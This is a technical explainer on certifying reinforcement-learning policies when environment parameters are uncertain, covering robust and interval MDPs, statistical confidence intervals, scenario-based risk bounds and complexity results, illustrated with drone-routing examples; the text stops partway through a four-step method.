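# Reinforcement-learning policies with robustness certificates when the environment's parameters are uncertain

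## Policies, uncertain parameters and what a certificate says

Reinforcement learning finds a decision rule, called a policy, by trial and error. A program acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, collects rewards, and adjusts its policy to collect more. The
policy's performance is known only in the environments where it trained. Elsewhere, the wind may be stronger or a radio link may fail more often than in the simulator. A robustness certificate is a proof that a particular policy still reaches a stated level of performance or safety when such parameters vary within stated limits. Researchers in AI, operations research, formal verification and control theory all produce such certificates, but they disagree about what a certificate should guarantee.

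### The model

Most of this work describes the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states, actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), which give the chance of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π chooses an action based on the current state or, in more general versions, the whole history.

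The value of a policy is the reward it collects on average. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it as the discounted return

R(π, P) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In safety problems people often prefer a simpler measure: the probability of reaching a goal without entering a forbidden state.

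A parametric MDP is an MDP whose transition probabilities are functions of parameters θ, such as wind strength or a failure rate. Fixing θ gives an ordinary MDP. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) writes J(π, θ) for the value of policy π in that MDP, where J can be either measure above. A very large model can depend on only a few parameters; the paper's drone benchmark has 15 parameters and 86,912 transitions. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) uses the example of a Mars rover that communicates with its controller over two unreliable satellite channels. The probability that a message gets through at a given position is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. The engineers know the weights v₁ and v₂, which depend on the position, but not the channel reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂.

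The uncertainty set is the set of parameter values, or of transition probabilities themselves, that a guarantee covers. A robust MDP is an MDP with such a set, in which a policy is judged by its worst result over the set. The most common kind is the interval MDP, where each transition probability is known only to lie between a lower and an upper bound. The bounds can come from engineering knowledge or from data, for instance as a margin around each observed frequency.

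### A drone with two routes

Schnitzer and colleagues motivate their 2024 paper with a drone that can take a short route past obstacles in light wind, or a longer, less cluttered detour. In a simplified version of that choice, the drone must reach a landing pad, and the short route has two crossings. A crosswind of strength θ pushes the drone toward the obstacles at the first crossing and away from them at the second, so the crossings succeed with probability 1 − θ and 0.6 + θ, respectively. The detour succeeds with probability 0.55 in any wind. The operator knows only that θ lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and stays the same throughout the flight.

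Taking J as the probability of arrival, the short route has the value

J(short, θ) = (1 − θ)(0.6 + θ) = 0.64 − (θ − 0.2)².

| Wind θ | First crossing | Second crossing | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

The short route's value peaks at θ = 0.2 and falls equally on both sides, so its true worst case is 0.63, at both ends of the range. When the wind makes one crossing worse, it makes the other better, which offsets most of the loss. The short route beats the detour in every wind the operator considers possible.

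### Chance and ignorance

Even an operator who knew that θ was exactly 0.2 would lose 36 flights in 100 on the short route. This chance within one environment is called aleatoric uncertainty. Not knowing whether θ is 0.1 or 0.3 is epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance of which environment the drone is in. More data reduces epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both with a car. If the same force is applied to the car many times, it reaches a slightly different speed each time, for reasons nobody can track in enough detail to predict. This variation is aleatoric. If the engineers know only that the car weighs between 950 and 1,050 kg, their uncertainty about its weight is epistemic, and they could remove it by weighing the car.

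A certificate treats chance and ignorance differently. J(π, θ) already averages over chance, so a certified value of 0.63 means that at least 63 flights in 100 arrive on average, not that any particular flight will. The guarantee is robust only to ignorance of where θ lies within its range. If an analyst treated each gust as an opponent's choice, the opponent would choose a crash at the first crossing every time, and the short route's certified value would be zero. Badings and colleagues say more generally that treating chance robustly can be much more conservative than treating it probabilistically, though they allow that safety constraints sometimes justify it.

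It is harder to decide whether to assign probabilities to uncertainty that comes from ignorance. Badings and colleagues see no logical justification for doing so when only an interval is known for a parameter such as a car's mass. If someone knows how likely each value is, a probabilistic model can represent this kind of uncertainty too. Much of the disagreement about certificates is over whether such knowledge exists for the environment being modeled.

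### Changed dynamics and tampered observations

Other reinforcement-learning research uses the term "certified robustness" for a different problem, in which the environment behaves as expected but the policy receives false readings of it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) introduced the standard model of this problem, the state-adversarial MDP. For example, a spoofed satellite signal changes the position that the drone's instruments show but not its true position, whereas strong wind changes where the drone goes.

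A change of dynamics leaves the action at π(s) but draws the next state from P_θ instead of P. Tampering leaves P unchanged but changes the action to π(s + δ), where δ is the error in the reading. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) derives certificates for tampering, which are lower bounds on performance that hold as long as the total size of the errors over an episode stays within a budget. These bounds do not cover wind. For example, a policy that ignored its instruments and always flew the short route would be perfectly robust to tampering, but its success rate would still depend on θ.

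The word "robust" covers both problems, which confuses readers, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) explicitly warns against mixing them up. Certificates about changed dynamics are the ones that matter for uncertain parameters. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) also tested 17 robust algorithms against 273 kinds of disturbance and found that the disturbance a method is said to target does not reliably predict where it does well.

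### Three forms of guarantee

Write c for the certified value, the performance level that the certificate guarantees. The simplest form of guarantee holds for every environment in the uncertainty set Θ:

J(π, θ) ≥ c for every θ in Θ.

For the short route, the highest c that makes this true is 0.63. Grand-Clément separates policy evaluation, which is finding a given policy's worst value over the set, from the robust MDP problem, which is finding the policy whose worst value is highest. A certificate needs only policy evaluation, and a lower bound on the worst value is enough. So the policy can come from anywhere, including a neural network that nobody understands, provided someone can bound its worst value from below.

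The guaranteed quantity need not be the value itself. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, bound the loss compared with the best policy for the same θ:

J*(θ) − J(π, θ) ≤ Δ for every θ in Θ,

where J*(θ) is the best value anyone could reach knowing θ. By this measure the short route loses nothing and the detour loses up to 0.09. Song and Marrero apply the idea to blood-pressure treatment, where doctor and patient may choose among several recommended drugs and the bound has to hold whatever they choose. With a loss limit of 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years (a year in full health counts as one), they could certify a choice of treatments for 93.6% of about 32 million American adults with more than one admissible treatment. When they ignored the uncertainty in future blood pressure and cholesterol, the same construction met the limit for only 0.2%.

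A weaker form lets a small share ε of environments fall short. It needs a probability distribution ℙ over θ, though not necessarily one that anybody can write down:

ℙ{θ : J(π, θ) < c} ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is the violation risk, the probability that the policy achieves less than its certified value in a newly drawn environment. If every wind between 0.1 and 0.3 were equally likely, accepting a 10% risk would raise the short route's certified value from 0.63 to 0.6319. This gain is tiny because the wind hardly affects this route. The gain is larger when a few rare conditions are far worse than the rest.

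Both forms assume that the analyst can work out J and knows the set, or has some hold on the distribution. In practice much of that comes from a finite sample, and an unlucky sample can mislead. The third form therefore attaches a confidence level 1 − η to one of the other two:

Pr{J(π, θ) ≥ c for every θ in Θ} ≥ 1 − η, or

Pr{ℙ{θ : J(π, θ) < c} ≤ ε} ≥ 1 − η.

The outer probability is over the data. If a team collected fresh data and computed a new certificate many times, at most a share η of the certificates would be false. This is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. In the worst-case version, researchers often use the data to build the set. In the 2026 paper, Schnitzer and colleagues turn transition counts into a region that contains the true parameters with the chosen confidence. The policy's worst value over that region is then a lower bound on its true value with the same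 confidence.

For the drone benchmark in the 2024 paper, Schnitzer and colleagues certified a success probability of 0.71 with ε = 0.027 and η = 0.01. This means the policy's success probability has at most a 2.7% chance (ε) of falling below 0.71 under a new set of weather conditions, and the procedure behind that claim goes wrong for at most 1% of data sets (η). When the policy was tested on 1,000 fresh environments, its success probability fell below 0.71 in about 0.3% of them.

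All three forms fix the policy first and then consider the environments it may face. The claim "for every wind there is a good route" is weaker, since the drone may not know the wind when it has to choose. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that some earlier work on parametric MDPs proved only this weaker claim. The guarantees also hold only under their assumptions. The certificate for 0.63 does not cover θ = 0.4, for example, where the short route succeeds with probability 0.60.

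### Two meanings of "too conservative"

The standard complaint about robust methods is that they are too conservative. People mean two different things by it, and the remedies differ.

A certificate is loose when the certified value is well below the policy's true worst case. The policy itself may still be perfectly good. For example, a method that lets the wind take its worst value at each crossing separately (rectangular uncertainty) certifies only 0.49 for the short route, whose true worst case is 0.63. A better proof would close this gap. In other cases, more data would help. Certificates can also be very tight. In the drone benchmark, the certified value is 0.7100, and the value in the worst of the sampled environments is 0.7110. The researchers knew the second figure but hid it from the algorithm.

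The other is a cautious policy, one that gives up performance in likely environments to do better in the worst ones. Its certificate can still be exact. Suppose the short route had only the first crossing, with success probability 1 − θ, and the detour succeeded with probability 0.75. The worst-case success probabilities are then 0.70 for the short route and 0.75 for the detour, so a worst-case planner takes the detour and its certified value of 0.75 is exact. But the short route is better whenever θ is below 0.25, and at θ = 0.1 the detour's success probability is 15 percentage points lower. A sharper proof would not recover that loss. The planner would need a different objective, such as a good average result or a good result in most winds.

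Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) make this second complaint in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. They note that wind does not depend on the drone's policy, so planning only for the most harmful wind may be excessive. They also show that the worst case can fail to separate good policies from bad ones. In their two-state example, one action reaches the rewarding state with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ ranges from 0 to 0.5. The worst case is ξ = 0, where both actions are worthless, so every policy has the same worst-case value. The second action is strictly better at any other ξ, but a planner who considers only the worst case has no reason to choose it.

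Each of the two problems can make the other worse. In the original drone example, a planner who compares the loose bound of 0.49 with the detour's 0.55 will take the detour. The detour is worse in every possible wind, so the loose bound leads to lost flights with no gain in safety. In the other direction, Li and colleagues, working on tampered observations, found that making a policy more risk-averse in training first raised its certified bounds and then, past some point, lowered them. It therefore makes sense to ask of any method both how far its certified value lies below the true value and how much performance its policy gives up in ordinary conditions.

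### Four views of what to guarantee

One view is that a policy for a high-stakes task should come with a value that holds for every model in an explicit set, even the unlikely ones. A second view is that a small, stated risk of falling short is acceptable, and that sampled environments can be used to bound that risk for unseen environments. Control theorists, who typically take a third view, start from equations of motion with uncertain parameters, such as the drone model of Badings and colleagues, in which the mass lies somewhere in an interval. They try to prove that the system stays within safe limits or settles at its target for every allowed parameter value. The fourth view is that the practical approach for complex robots is domain randomization, which means training in simulation while randomly varying the simulator's parameters, followed by thorough testing, even though the training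 itself gives no guarantee.

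## The case for guaranteeing the worst case over a set of models

An engineer often knows how strong the wind can get but not how often it gets that strong. A worst-case guarantee requires only the maximum strength, so nobody has to justify a probability distribution over environments. This matters most when rare conditions cause crashes, because there is usually little data on how often those conditions occur. Someone responsible for a single aircraft may also care little about average performance across environments, since the aircraft has to fly in whichever one it encounters.

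The idea dates from the 1970s. In 2005 Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that a small change to the standard planning algorithm is enough to compute the worst case. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended the theory to a wider class of uncertainty sets in 2013.

### The robust Bellman equation

Let v(s) be the reward that a policy π collects on average from state s onward. If the transition probabilities P are known, then v satisfies the Bellman equation, in which a = π(s) is the policy's action:

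v(s) = Σ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)].

The sum is over the possible next states s′, so the value of a state is the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state that step leads to.

Now suppose the analyst knows only that the distribution over next states lies in a set 𝒫(s, a). Imagine an opponent who picks a distribution p from this set at every step and wants the total reward to be as low as possible. If the opponent already knows the worst-case value of each next state, the best choice in s is the p that minimizes the expression above:

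v(s) = min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)].

Grand-Clément derives this by treating the opponent's task as an MDP. The opponent's actions are the allowed distributions and the rewards change sign, so standard MDP results apply. The derivation needs rectangular uncertainty, meaning that the opponent's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another.

This version evaluates a given policy. To find the policy with the best worst case, the planner also maximizes over actions:

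v(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)].

This is the robust Bellman equation.

### Why repeated application converges

The right-hand side turns one table of values into another. Robust value iteration starts with any table and applies the right-hand side repeatedly.

Repeating this update converges because each round multiplies the distance between any two tables, measured as their largest difference in any state, by at most γ. If two tables differ by at most d in every state, their averages under any single distribution p also differ by at most d, and discounting reduces this bound to γd. Taking the minimum over p or the maximum over actions cannot increase the difference, because if every candidate changes by at most γd, so does the lowest or highest of them. Exactly one table therefore solves the equation, and the error after t rounds is at most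 γᵗ times the initial error. With γ = 0.95, 90 rounds reduce the error to less than 1% of its initial value. Grand-Clément also gives a stopping rule. If one more round would change no entry by more than ε(1 − γ), the current table is within ε of the solution.

Problems about reaching a goal usually have no discount, so this argument does not apply to them. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual substitute. The table starts at 1 for goal states and 0 everywhere else. After i rounds it holds the probability of reaching the goal within i steps, which rises toward the probability of ever reaching it and never exceeds it. With the worst case built into each round, the table stays below the true value throughout, so an analyst who stops early still has a valid certificate. A second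 computation, which approaches the true value from above, shows how much the certificate could still improve.

### Why the solution is a lower bound

Let v solve the equation for a policy π, and let P be any model in the set. The minimum over the set cannot exceed the result for P in particular, so in every state

v(s) ≤ Σ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)].

One round of ordinary evaluation under P never lowers any entry of v. The next round starts from values at least as high, so it cannot lower any entry either. These rounds converge to the policy's true value under P, so v is at or below that value in every state.

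The proof uses only the inequality, so any table that satisfies v(s) ≤ min over p of the bracketed sum in every state is a valid certificate, though it may be loose. An inspector can check the table in a single pass over the states, without trusting the software that produced it. If the policy is a neural network and the model is finite, running the network once in each state gives the actions to check.

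The proof also holds if the probabilities P change from one step to the next, as long as P stays in the set. Jansen (2024), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty (Meets Neurosymbolic AI)*, credits Iyengar with proving that, for sets that allow a separate worst case for each state and action, the worst-case value is the same whether the opponent fixes P once or picks a new P at every step.

### The inner minimization with three next states

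In an interval MDP, minimizing over the transition probabilities p takes little more than sorting the possible next states by value. Suppose a drone enters a crossing and ends up in clear air, off course or in a crash. Its probability of then reaching its destination is 1 from clear air, 0.6 from off course and 0 after a crash. The engineers have estimated the probability of each of the three outcomes to within 0.1.

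| Next state | Value | Estimated probability | Interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Off course | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Crash | 0 | 0.10 | 0 to 0.20 | 0.20 |

The opponent first gives each next state its lower bound, which uses up 0.55 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.70. The remaining 0.30 goes to the worst states first. The crash takes 0.20, which is its limit, and the last 0.10 raises "off course" to 0.25. The worst-case value is then

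0.55 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.70,

compared with 0.80 under the estimates. No allowed distribution does worse, because any further change would move probability from a lower-valued state to a higher-valued one. The probabilities also have to add up to 1, which protects the drone: the opponent cannot push both "clear air" and "off course" to their lower bounds, because the crash cannot absorb what is left.

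The algorithm sorts the next states again each round because their order may change as the values change.

### From counts to intervals

To build intervals from data, suppose a log contains n samples of action a in state s, of which k led to s′. The estimate of the transition probability p is p̂ = k/n. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off it can be:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ c) ≤ 2 exp(−2nc²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable error probability δ and solving for c gives the half-width of the interval:

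c = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) contains the one-sided version of this derivation.

The certificate is safe only if all the intervals are right at once. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is wrong is no more than the sum of their individual error probabilities. An analyst who accepts a total error of η therefore usually gives each of K transitions a budget of η/K. With η = 0.01 and 10,000 transitions, each interval gets 10⁻⁶. For a transition with 1,000 samples, the half-width is

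√(ln(2,000,000) / 2,000) ≈ √(14.5 / 2,000) ≈ 0.085.

Splitting the 1% among the intervals widens each one fairly little, because δ appears inside a logarithm. A single interval given the entire 1% would still have a half-width of 0.051. Halving the width takes four times as many samples, so reducing the half-width from 0.085 to 0.01 would take about 72,500 samples of every state-action pair.

If every interval contains the true parameter value, each policy's worst-case value is a lower bound on its actual value, for all policies simultaneously. The analyst can therefore use the data that produced the intervals to compare thousands of policies and keep the one with the highest bound, without invalidating that bound. This does not hold for success rates from test flights, because the highest of a thousand measured rates is probably partly due to luck.

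*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applied this method to reinforcement learning, using Hoeffding intervals and splitting the budget over all possible next states. It called the guarantee a standard result. In the loop Jansen describes, the program collects data, learns an interval MDP, computes a robust policy and repeats, so a robust policy is available at any time.

A short log supports only loose bounds on transition probabilities, as a small example from Jansen shows. The model has four uncertain transitions and a total error budget of 1%. After 20 samples, a transition with an estimated probability of 0.65 gets an interval from 0.241 to 1. Jansen calls the amount of data needed for useful guarantees enormous, and also presents an alternative that needs less data, called linearly updating intervals. These blend a prior interval with the observed frequency and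 adapt quickly when the environment changes, but they have no formal guarantee. In one example, 50 successes in 100 trials give an interval of 0.45 to 0.55. If the true probability were exactly 0.5, intervals built this way would miss it about 27% of the time.

Estimating probabilities from counts also requires that the same fixed probabilities produced all the samples. If a log mixes calm and windy days, the resulting interval surrounds an average of the two and may contain neither the calm-day probability nor the windy-day one.

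### How small margins add up

The worst case applies at every step, so even modest intervals can make the certificate useless for a long task. Suppose a flight has ten stages that must all succeed, and each stage succeeded in 950 of 1,000 trials. The estimated chance of arrival is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. With the half-width of 0.085, each stage's lower bound is 0.865, and the certified value is only 0.23, which is too low for an operator who needs to show that most flights arrive. Collecting 100,000 samples of each stage would raise the certified value to 0.55.

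Defenders of the worst-case view can reply that this looseness comes from the statistical method, and that a better method reduces it. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded quantity, so it does not use the fact that a transition either happens or does not. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) compared the intervals it gives with two other kinds designed for such yes-or-no data.

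The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the values of p that make the observed count k plausible. At its upper end, a count of k or less would occur with probability δ/2, and at its lower end, a count of k or more would. The Wilson interval is based on a normal approximation. Uncorrected, it reaches the promised confidence only on average over possible values of p, which is not good enough for a certificate. A "continuity correction" widens the interval slightly so that it reaches that confidence for every p. Meggendorfer and colleagues found the corrected Wilson interval narrower for p̂ near ½ and Clopper–Pearson narrower for p̂ near 0 and 1.

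Safety problems often depend on probabilities near 0, where the improvement over Hoeffding's interval is large. Suppose 10 of 1,000 samples ended in a crash, and the error budget is again 10⁻⁶. Hoeffding's interval allows a crash probability of up to 0.095, while Clopper–Pearson's allows up to 0.035. The gain is smaller at p̂ = ½, where the corrected Wilson interval has a half-width of 0.077 and Hoeffding's has 0.085. For the ten-stage flight, Clopper–Pearson raises the certified value from 0.23 to 0.38 with no additional data. More recent work has followed this advice. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026), for example, splits the error budget evenly over the transitions that are actually random and uses Clopper–Pearson in all its experiments.

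Meggendorfer and colleagues also found ways to avoid spending the budget where it achieves nothing:

- An action with only one possible next state needs no interval, and an action with two needs only one, since the second probability is 1 minus the first.
- If an action is certain to reach the goal, the state's value is already 1, and the probabilities of its other actions do not matter.
- In some groups of states, the policy can get from any state to any other with certainty. All of them have the same chance of reaching the goal, so only the exits need estimating.

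Together with the tighter intervals, these savings cut the number of samples needed by a factor of up to 100 in their experiments. Schnitzer and colleagues add that when engineers know two transitions have the same probability, they can save more samples by pooling the data and using a single interval for both.

### Sets built from whole distributions

Intervals bound each transition probability separately. An L1-ball instead contains every distribution whose total absolute difference from the estimate, Σ |p(s′) − p̂(s′)|, is at most d. The opponent moves up to d/2 of probability from the best next states to the worst. In the three-state example, d = 0.2 lets the opponent move 0.1 from "clear air" to "crash", and the worst-case value is again 0.70.

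For an action with m possible next states, Weissman's inequality gives the radius

d = √(2 ln((2ᵐ − 2) / δ) / n),

where δ is the budget for the whole distribution. With two or three next states and the same total budget, the opponent can move exactly as much probability as with Hoeffding intervals, so long as no probability reaches 0 or 1. In principle the ball has an advantage, because it treats the probabilities as parts of one distribution. Meggendorfer and colleagues nevertheless recommend intervals. They cite evidence that L1-balls scale poorly with the number of next states, and note that splitting each action into a chain of two-way choices minimizes the number of samples needed to prove a property. The L1 method then reduces to Hoeffding's, which the other intervals beat.

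### Looking at the data more than once

An anytime loop computes new intervals as data arrives and stops when they are narrow enough. Kueffner and colleagues found that most earlier work on this kind of learning handled the repetition incorrectly. A 99% confidence interval is reliable at a sample size fixed in advance, but a program that keeps recalculating until the result looks good has many chances to stop when the interval is wrong. They also proved that for the standard intervals, including Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson, at a small enough error level, there are transition probabilities for which an endless series of intervals is certain to miss the true value at some point.

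One repair is to divide the error budget over the planned looks at the data as well as over the transitions. Kueffner and colleagues prefer confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at all sample sizes at once. In one construction, the analyst starts with one unit of imaginary money for each candidate value q of the transition probability and bets against q at odds that would be fair if q were correct. If q is correct, the money stays at 1 on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The analyst rules out q if the money reaches 1/δ, and the values that remain form the interval. The tool built on this idea needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art.

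Intervals on transition probabilities, however wide, don't cover a next state that nobody has thought of. Kueffner and colleagues point out that the analyst must know either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for every possible transition. Otherwise, a fatal transition could be too rare to appear in any finite log and yet, over an unlimited horizon, still determine whether the drone ever arrives.

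### Learning the parts of a state separately

Large models also need more data, because the data has to cover every state. A drone whose state combines 100 positions, 10 battery levels and 10 wind readings has 10,000 states, and most of them will appear in the log rarely or never. But if the battery drains the same way wherever the drone is, one small table describes the drain, and every recorded step adds a sample to it.

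*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) builds its uncertainty sets from parts of the state, called factors, instead of from complete states. The combined set can need exponentially many constraints, so the method replaces it with a convex set that is easier to minimize over. If the replacement contains the original set, the bound remains valid, because the minimum over a larger set cannot be higher. The method's guarantees were substantially tighter than those of earlier methods for learning factored models. The gain depends on engineers correctly identifying which parts of the state influence each other.

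### What a computer can solve efficiently

Intervals and L1-balls are both polytopes, sets defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, studied polytopes that allow a separate worst case for each state and action. For these sets, computing the worst-case value of a given deterministic policy takes polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

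The proof turns the lower-bound argument into the optimization problem of finding the highest table v that satisfies v(s) ≤ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) v(s′) for every allowed p, where R(s, a) is the reward for that step. This gives infinitely many constraints, one for each p. Linear-programming duality replaces them with a short list, which leaves an ordinary linear program of manageable size. Earlier results covered special cases, such as sets given as a list of their corner points. That format is awkward in practice because a set described by a few inequalities can have an enormous number of corners.

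Finding the best policy may be harder. Pérez proves that robust policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, takes polynomial time when the discount factor γ is fixed. But the bound on the number of rounds grows with 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 10,000 for γ = 0.9999. If γ can be arbitrarily close to 1, deciding whether some policy reaches a given worst-case value is in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would also solve parity games, which are two-player games on graphs with no known polynomial-time algorithm. Linear programming, however, solves ordinary MDPs in polynomial time for any discount factor.

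| Uncertainty set | Best policy | Worst case of a given policy | Is there a policy with worst case ≥ c? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polytope, separate for each state and action | Deterministic | Polynomial | In NP; polynomial for a fixed discount factor |
| Polytope, separate for each state only | May need to randomize | Polynomial | In PSPACE |
| Coupled across states | May need memory and randomization | NP-hard in general | NP-hard in general |

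The middle row covers parameters that affect several actions in the same state. A policy can gain by randomizing among these actions, because a parameter value that is bad for one may be good for another. The known upper bound for this case is PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which may take far more than polynomial time. Jansen credits Wiesemann with the polynomial result for evaluating a policy in this case.

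When a parameter affects several states, even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means there is no known efficient algorithm for it. Grand-Clément proves this with the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once and return to the start. In the proof, the policy has only one action and earns a reward whenever it visits the starting point. The opponent tries to keep it away for as long as possible, and can reach the lowest conceivable value if and only if such a route exists.

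## The case for guaranteeing performance in most environments

A worst-case guarantee depends on the worst environment in the set, however rare it is. Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, give the example of a drone that can fly in most weather but may have no safe way to fly in a rare storm. If the set includes the storm, nobody can certify a useful value. They propose asking instead what share of days the drone can do its job.

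Guarding against rare conditions can also lead to the wrong policy. In one version of the drone example, the short route succeeds with probability 1 − θ and the detour with probability 0.75. If θ is at most 0.2 on 99 days in 100 and reaches 0.9 on the remaining day, when there is a storm, a worst-case planner compares success probabilities of 0.10 and 0.75 and takes the detour every day. An operator who accepts a violation risk of 1% can certify a success probability of 0.80 for the short route. The short route also loses fewer drones on average, at most 20.7 per 100 flights against 25 for the detour.

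Someone who prefers worst-case guarantees could leave the storm out of the set, but they would also be accepting the risk of a storm, without stating how large that risk is. For many parameters, the only natural limits are absurdly extreme values. In a betting game that Schnitzer and colleagues use as a benchmark, a player starts with 10 coins and has eight chances to bet, winning each bet with an unknown probability p. Their distribution for p has a mean of about 0.91 but allows any value between 0 and 1. If p is close to 0, the player loses nearly every bet, so the best worst-case policy never bets and ends with 10 coins. The policy they trained has a certified value of 30.65 coins, with a violation risk of at most 2.7%.

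The violation risk measures how often a policy falls short, but not by how much. The short route's certificate for 0.80 would be just as valid if the drone crashed on every stormy day. This kind of guarantee therefore suits an operator who flies in many different conditions and can tolerate a bad day. It's harder to defend when one failure does irreparable harm, or when the same people always bear the risk. If θ describes a manufacturing defect, for example, ε is the share of buyers whose drone underperforms for its whole life.

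### The scenario bound

An operator rarely knows the distribution ℙ of θ, but can often sample from it, for instance by operating on different days. The scenario approach, a method from control theory, needs only such samples. Calafiore and Campi (2005) showed in *Uncertain Convex Programs* that a solution that satisfies enough randomly sampled constraints will probably violate only a small share of all possible constraints. For a policy, each environment θ adds one constraint, J(π, θ) ≥ c.

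Fix the policy π, draw N environments independently from ℙ, and let c be the policy's lowest value in any of them. To bound the violation risk of c, let q be the value that marks off the worst share ε of environments. The policy gets q or less with probability at least ε, and strictly less than q with probability at most ε. If c is at or below q, its violation risk is at most ε and the certificate is true. The certificate can be false only if all N samples landed above q. Each sample does so with probability at most 1 − ε, so

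Pr{violation risk of c > ε} ≤ (1 − ε)ᴺ.

Setting the right-hand side equal to the acceptable error η gives

ε = 1 − η^(1/N).

With N = 300 and η = 0.01, ε is about 0.0152. If the lowest of the 300 values is 0.71, the operator can be 99% confident that the policy's value is below 0.71 in at most 1.52% of environments.

Campi and Garatti (2007) proved in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Robust Convex Programs* that the general form of this bound cannot be improved, because it is exact for problems they call fully supported. Taking the lowest of N values is such a problem when the values vary continuously, so the chance of a false certificate is then exactly (1 − ε)ᴺ.

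The argument does not depend on the number of states or parameters, so the drone model of Badings and colleagues, with 900 parameters and about 10,000 states, needs no more samples than a model with one parameter. Coupled uncertainty causes no difficulty either, because each sample fixes θ for the whole environment, and evaluating a policy in a known MDP is routine.

Raising the confidence takes far fewer additional environments than lowering the risk. For a risk of ε = 0.01, 459 environments are enough for 99% confidence, and 1,375 are enough for 99.9999%. The required number of environments, N, grows in proportion to 1/ε. At 99% confidence, a risk of one in a thousand takes 4,603 environments, and a risk of one in a million takes about 4.6 million. Where regulators or customers demand risks that small, sampling alone is unlikely to be enough.

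A team must also fix the policy before drawing the samples, because the best result of a search over policies is partly luck. Choosing among finished policies also weakens the guarantee. A team that tests 20 policies on the same 300 environments and keeps the one with the best certificate should allow each an error probability of η/20 instead of η, which raises ε from 0.0152 to 0.0250.

### Discarding the worst samples

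A certificate based on the lowest value depends on a single sample, which may be an extreme case such as a freak storm. Campi and Garatti (2010), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, extended the theory to solutions that ignore k of the N sampled constraints. Ignoring constraints gives a better solution at a higher risk.

For a policy, discarding the k worst samples means certifying the (k + 1)th lowest value. Its violation risk exceeds ε only if at most k samples landed at or below q. The probability of that is at most a binomial sum, so the analyst solves

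Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = η, with i running from 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. With k = 0 this is the basic bound. For N = 300 and η = 0.01, ε rises to about 0.043 with 5 samples discarded and 0.066 with 10. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much c improves, which in turn depends on how far the worst few environments lie from the rest.

The analyst has to choose k before seeing the values. An analyst who instead looks at all 300 possible certificates and picks the most attractive one needs an error budget of η/300 for each, which raises ε from 0.0152 to 0.0338 even if nothing is discarded.

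Badings and colleagues include this factor of N in a theorem for a different case, in which the target value is set in advance and some samples miss it. In their small example, 2 of 10 sampled environments miss the target, and the theorem guarantees with 90% confidence that at least 38.8% of all environments meet it. The factor is unnecessary in this case because, with the target set before sampling, each environment is an independent yes-or-no trial. A one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound gives 55% from the same data.

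### When the sampled environments are themselves unknown

So far the analyst could calculate J(π, θ) exactly in each sampled environment. In practice the operator may have only flight logs from each day, and know neither the wind nor the transition probabilities. The 2024 method of Schnitzer and colleagues handles both layers of uncertainty:

1. Draw environments from ℙ and divide them into a training set and a verification set.
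2. Train a policy on the training set, by any method.
3. Collect trajectories in each of the N verification environments and turn the transition counts into an interval MDP, which contains the true environment with probability at least 1 − γ.
4. Compute the policy's worst-case value over each interval MDP. If the interval MDP contains the true environment, this is a lower bound on the policy's value there.
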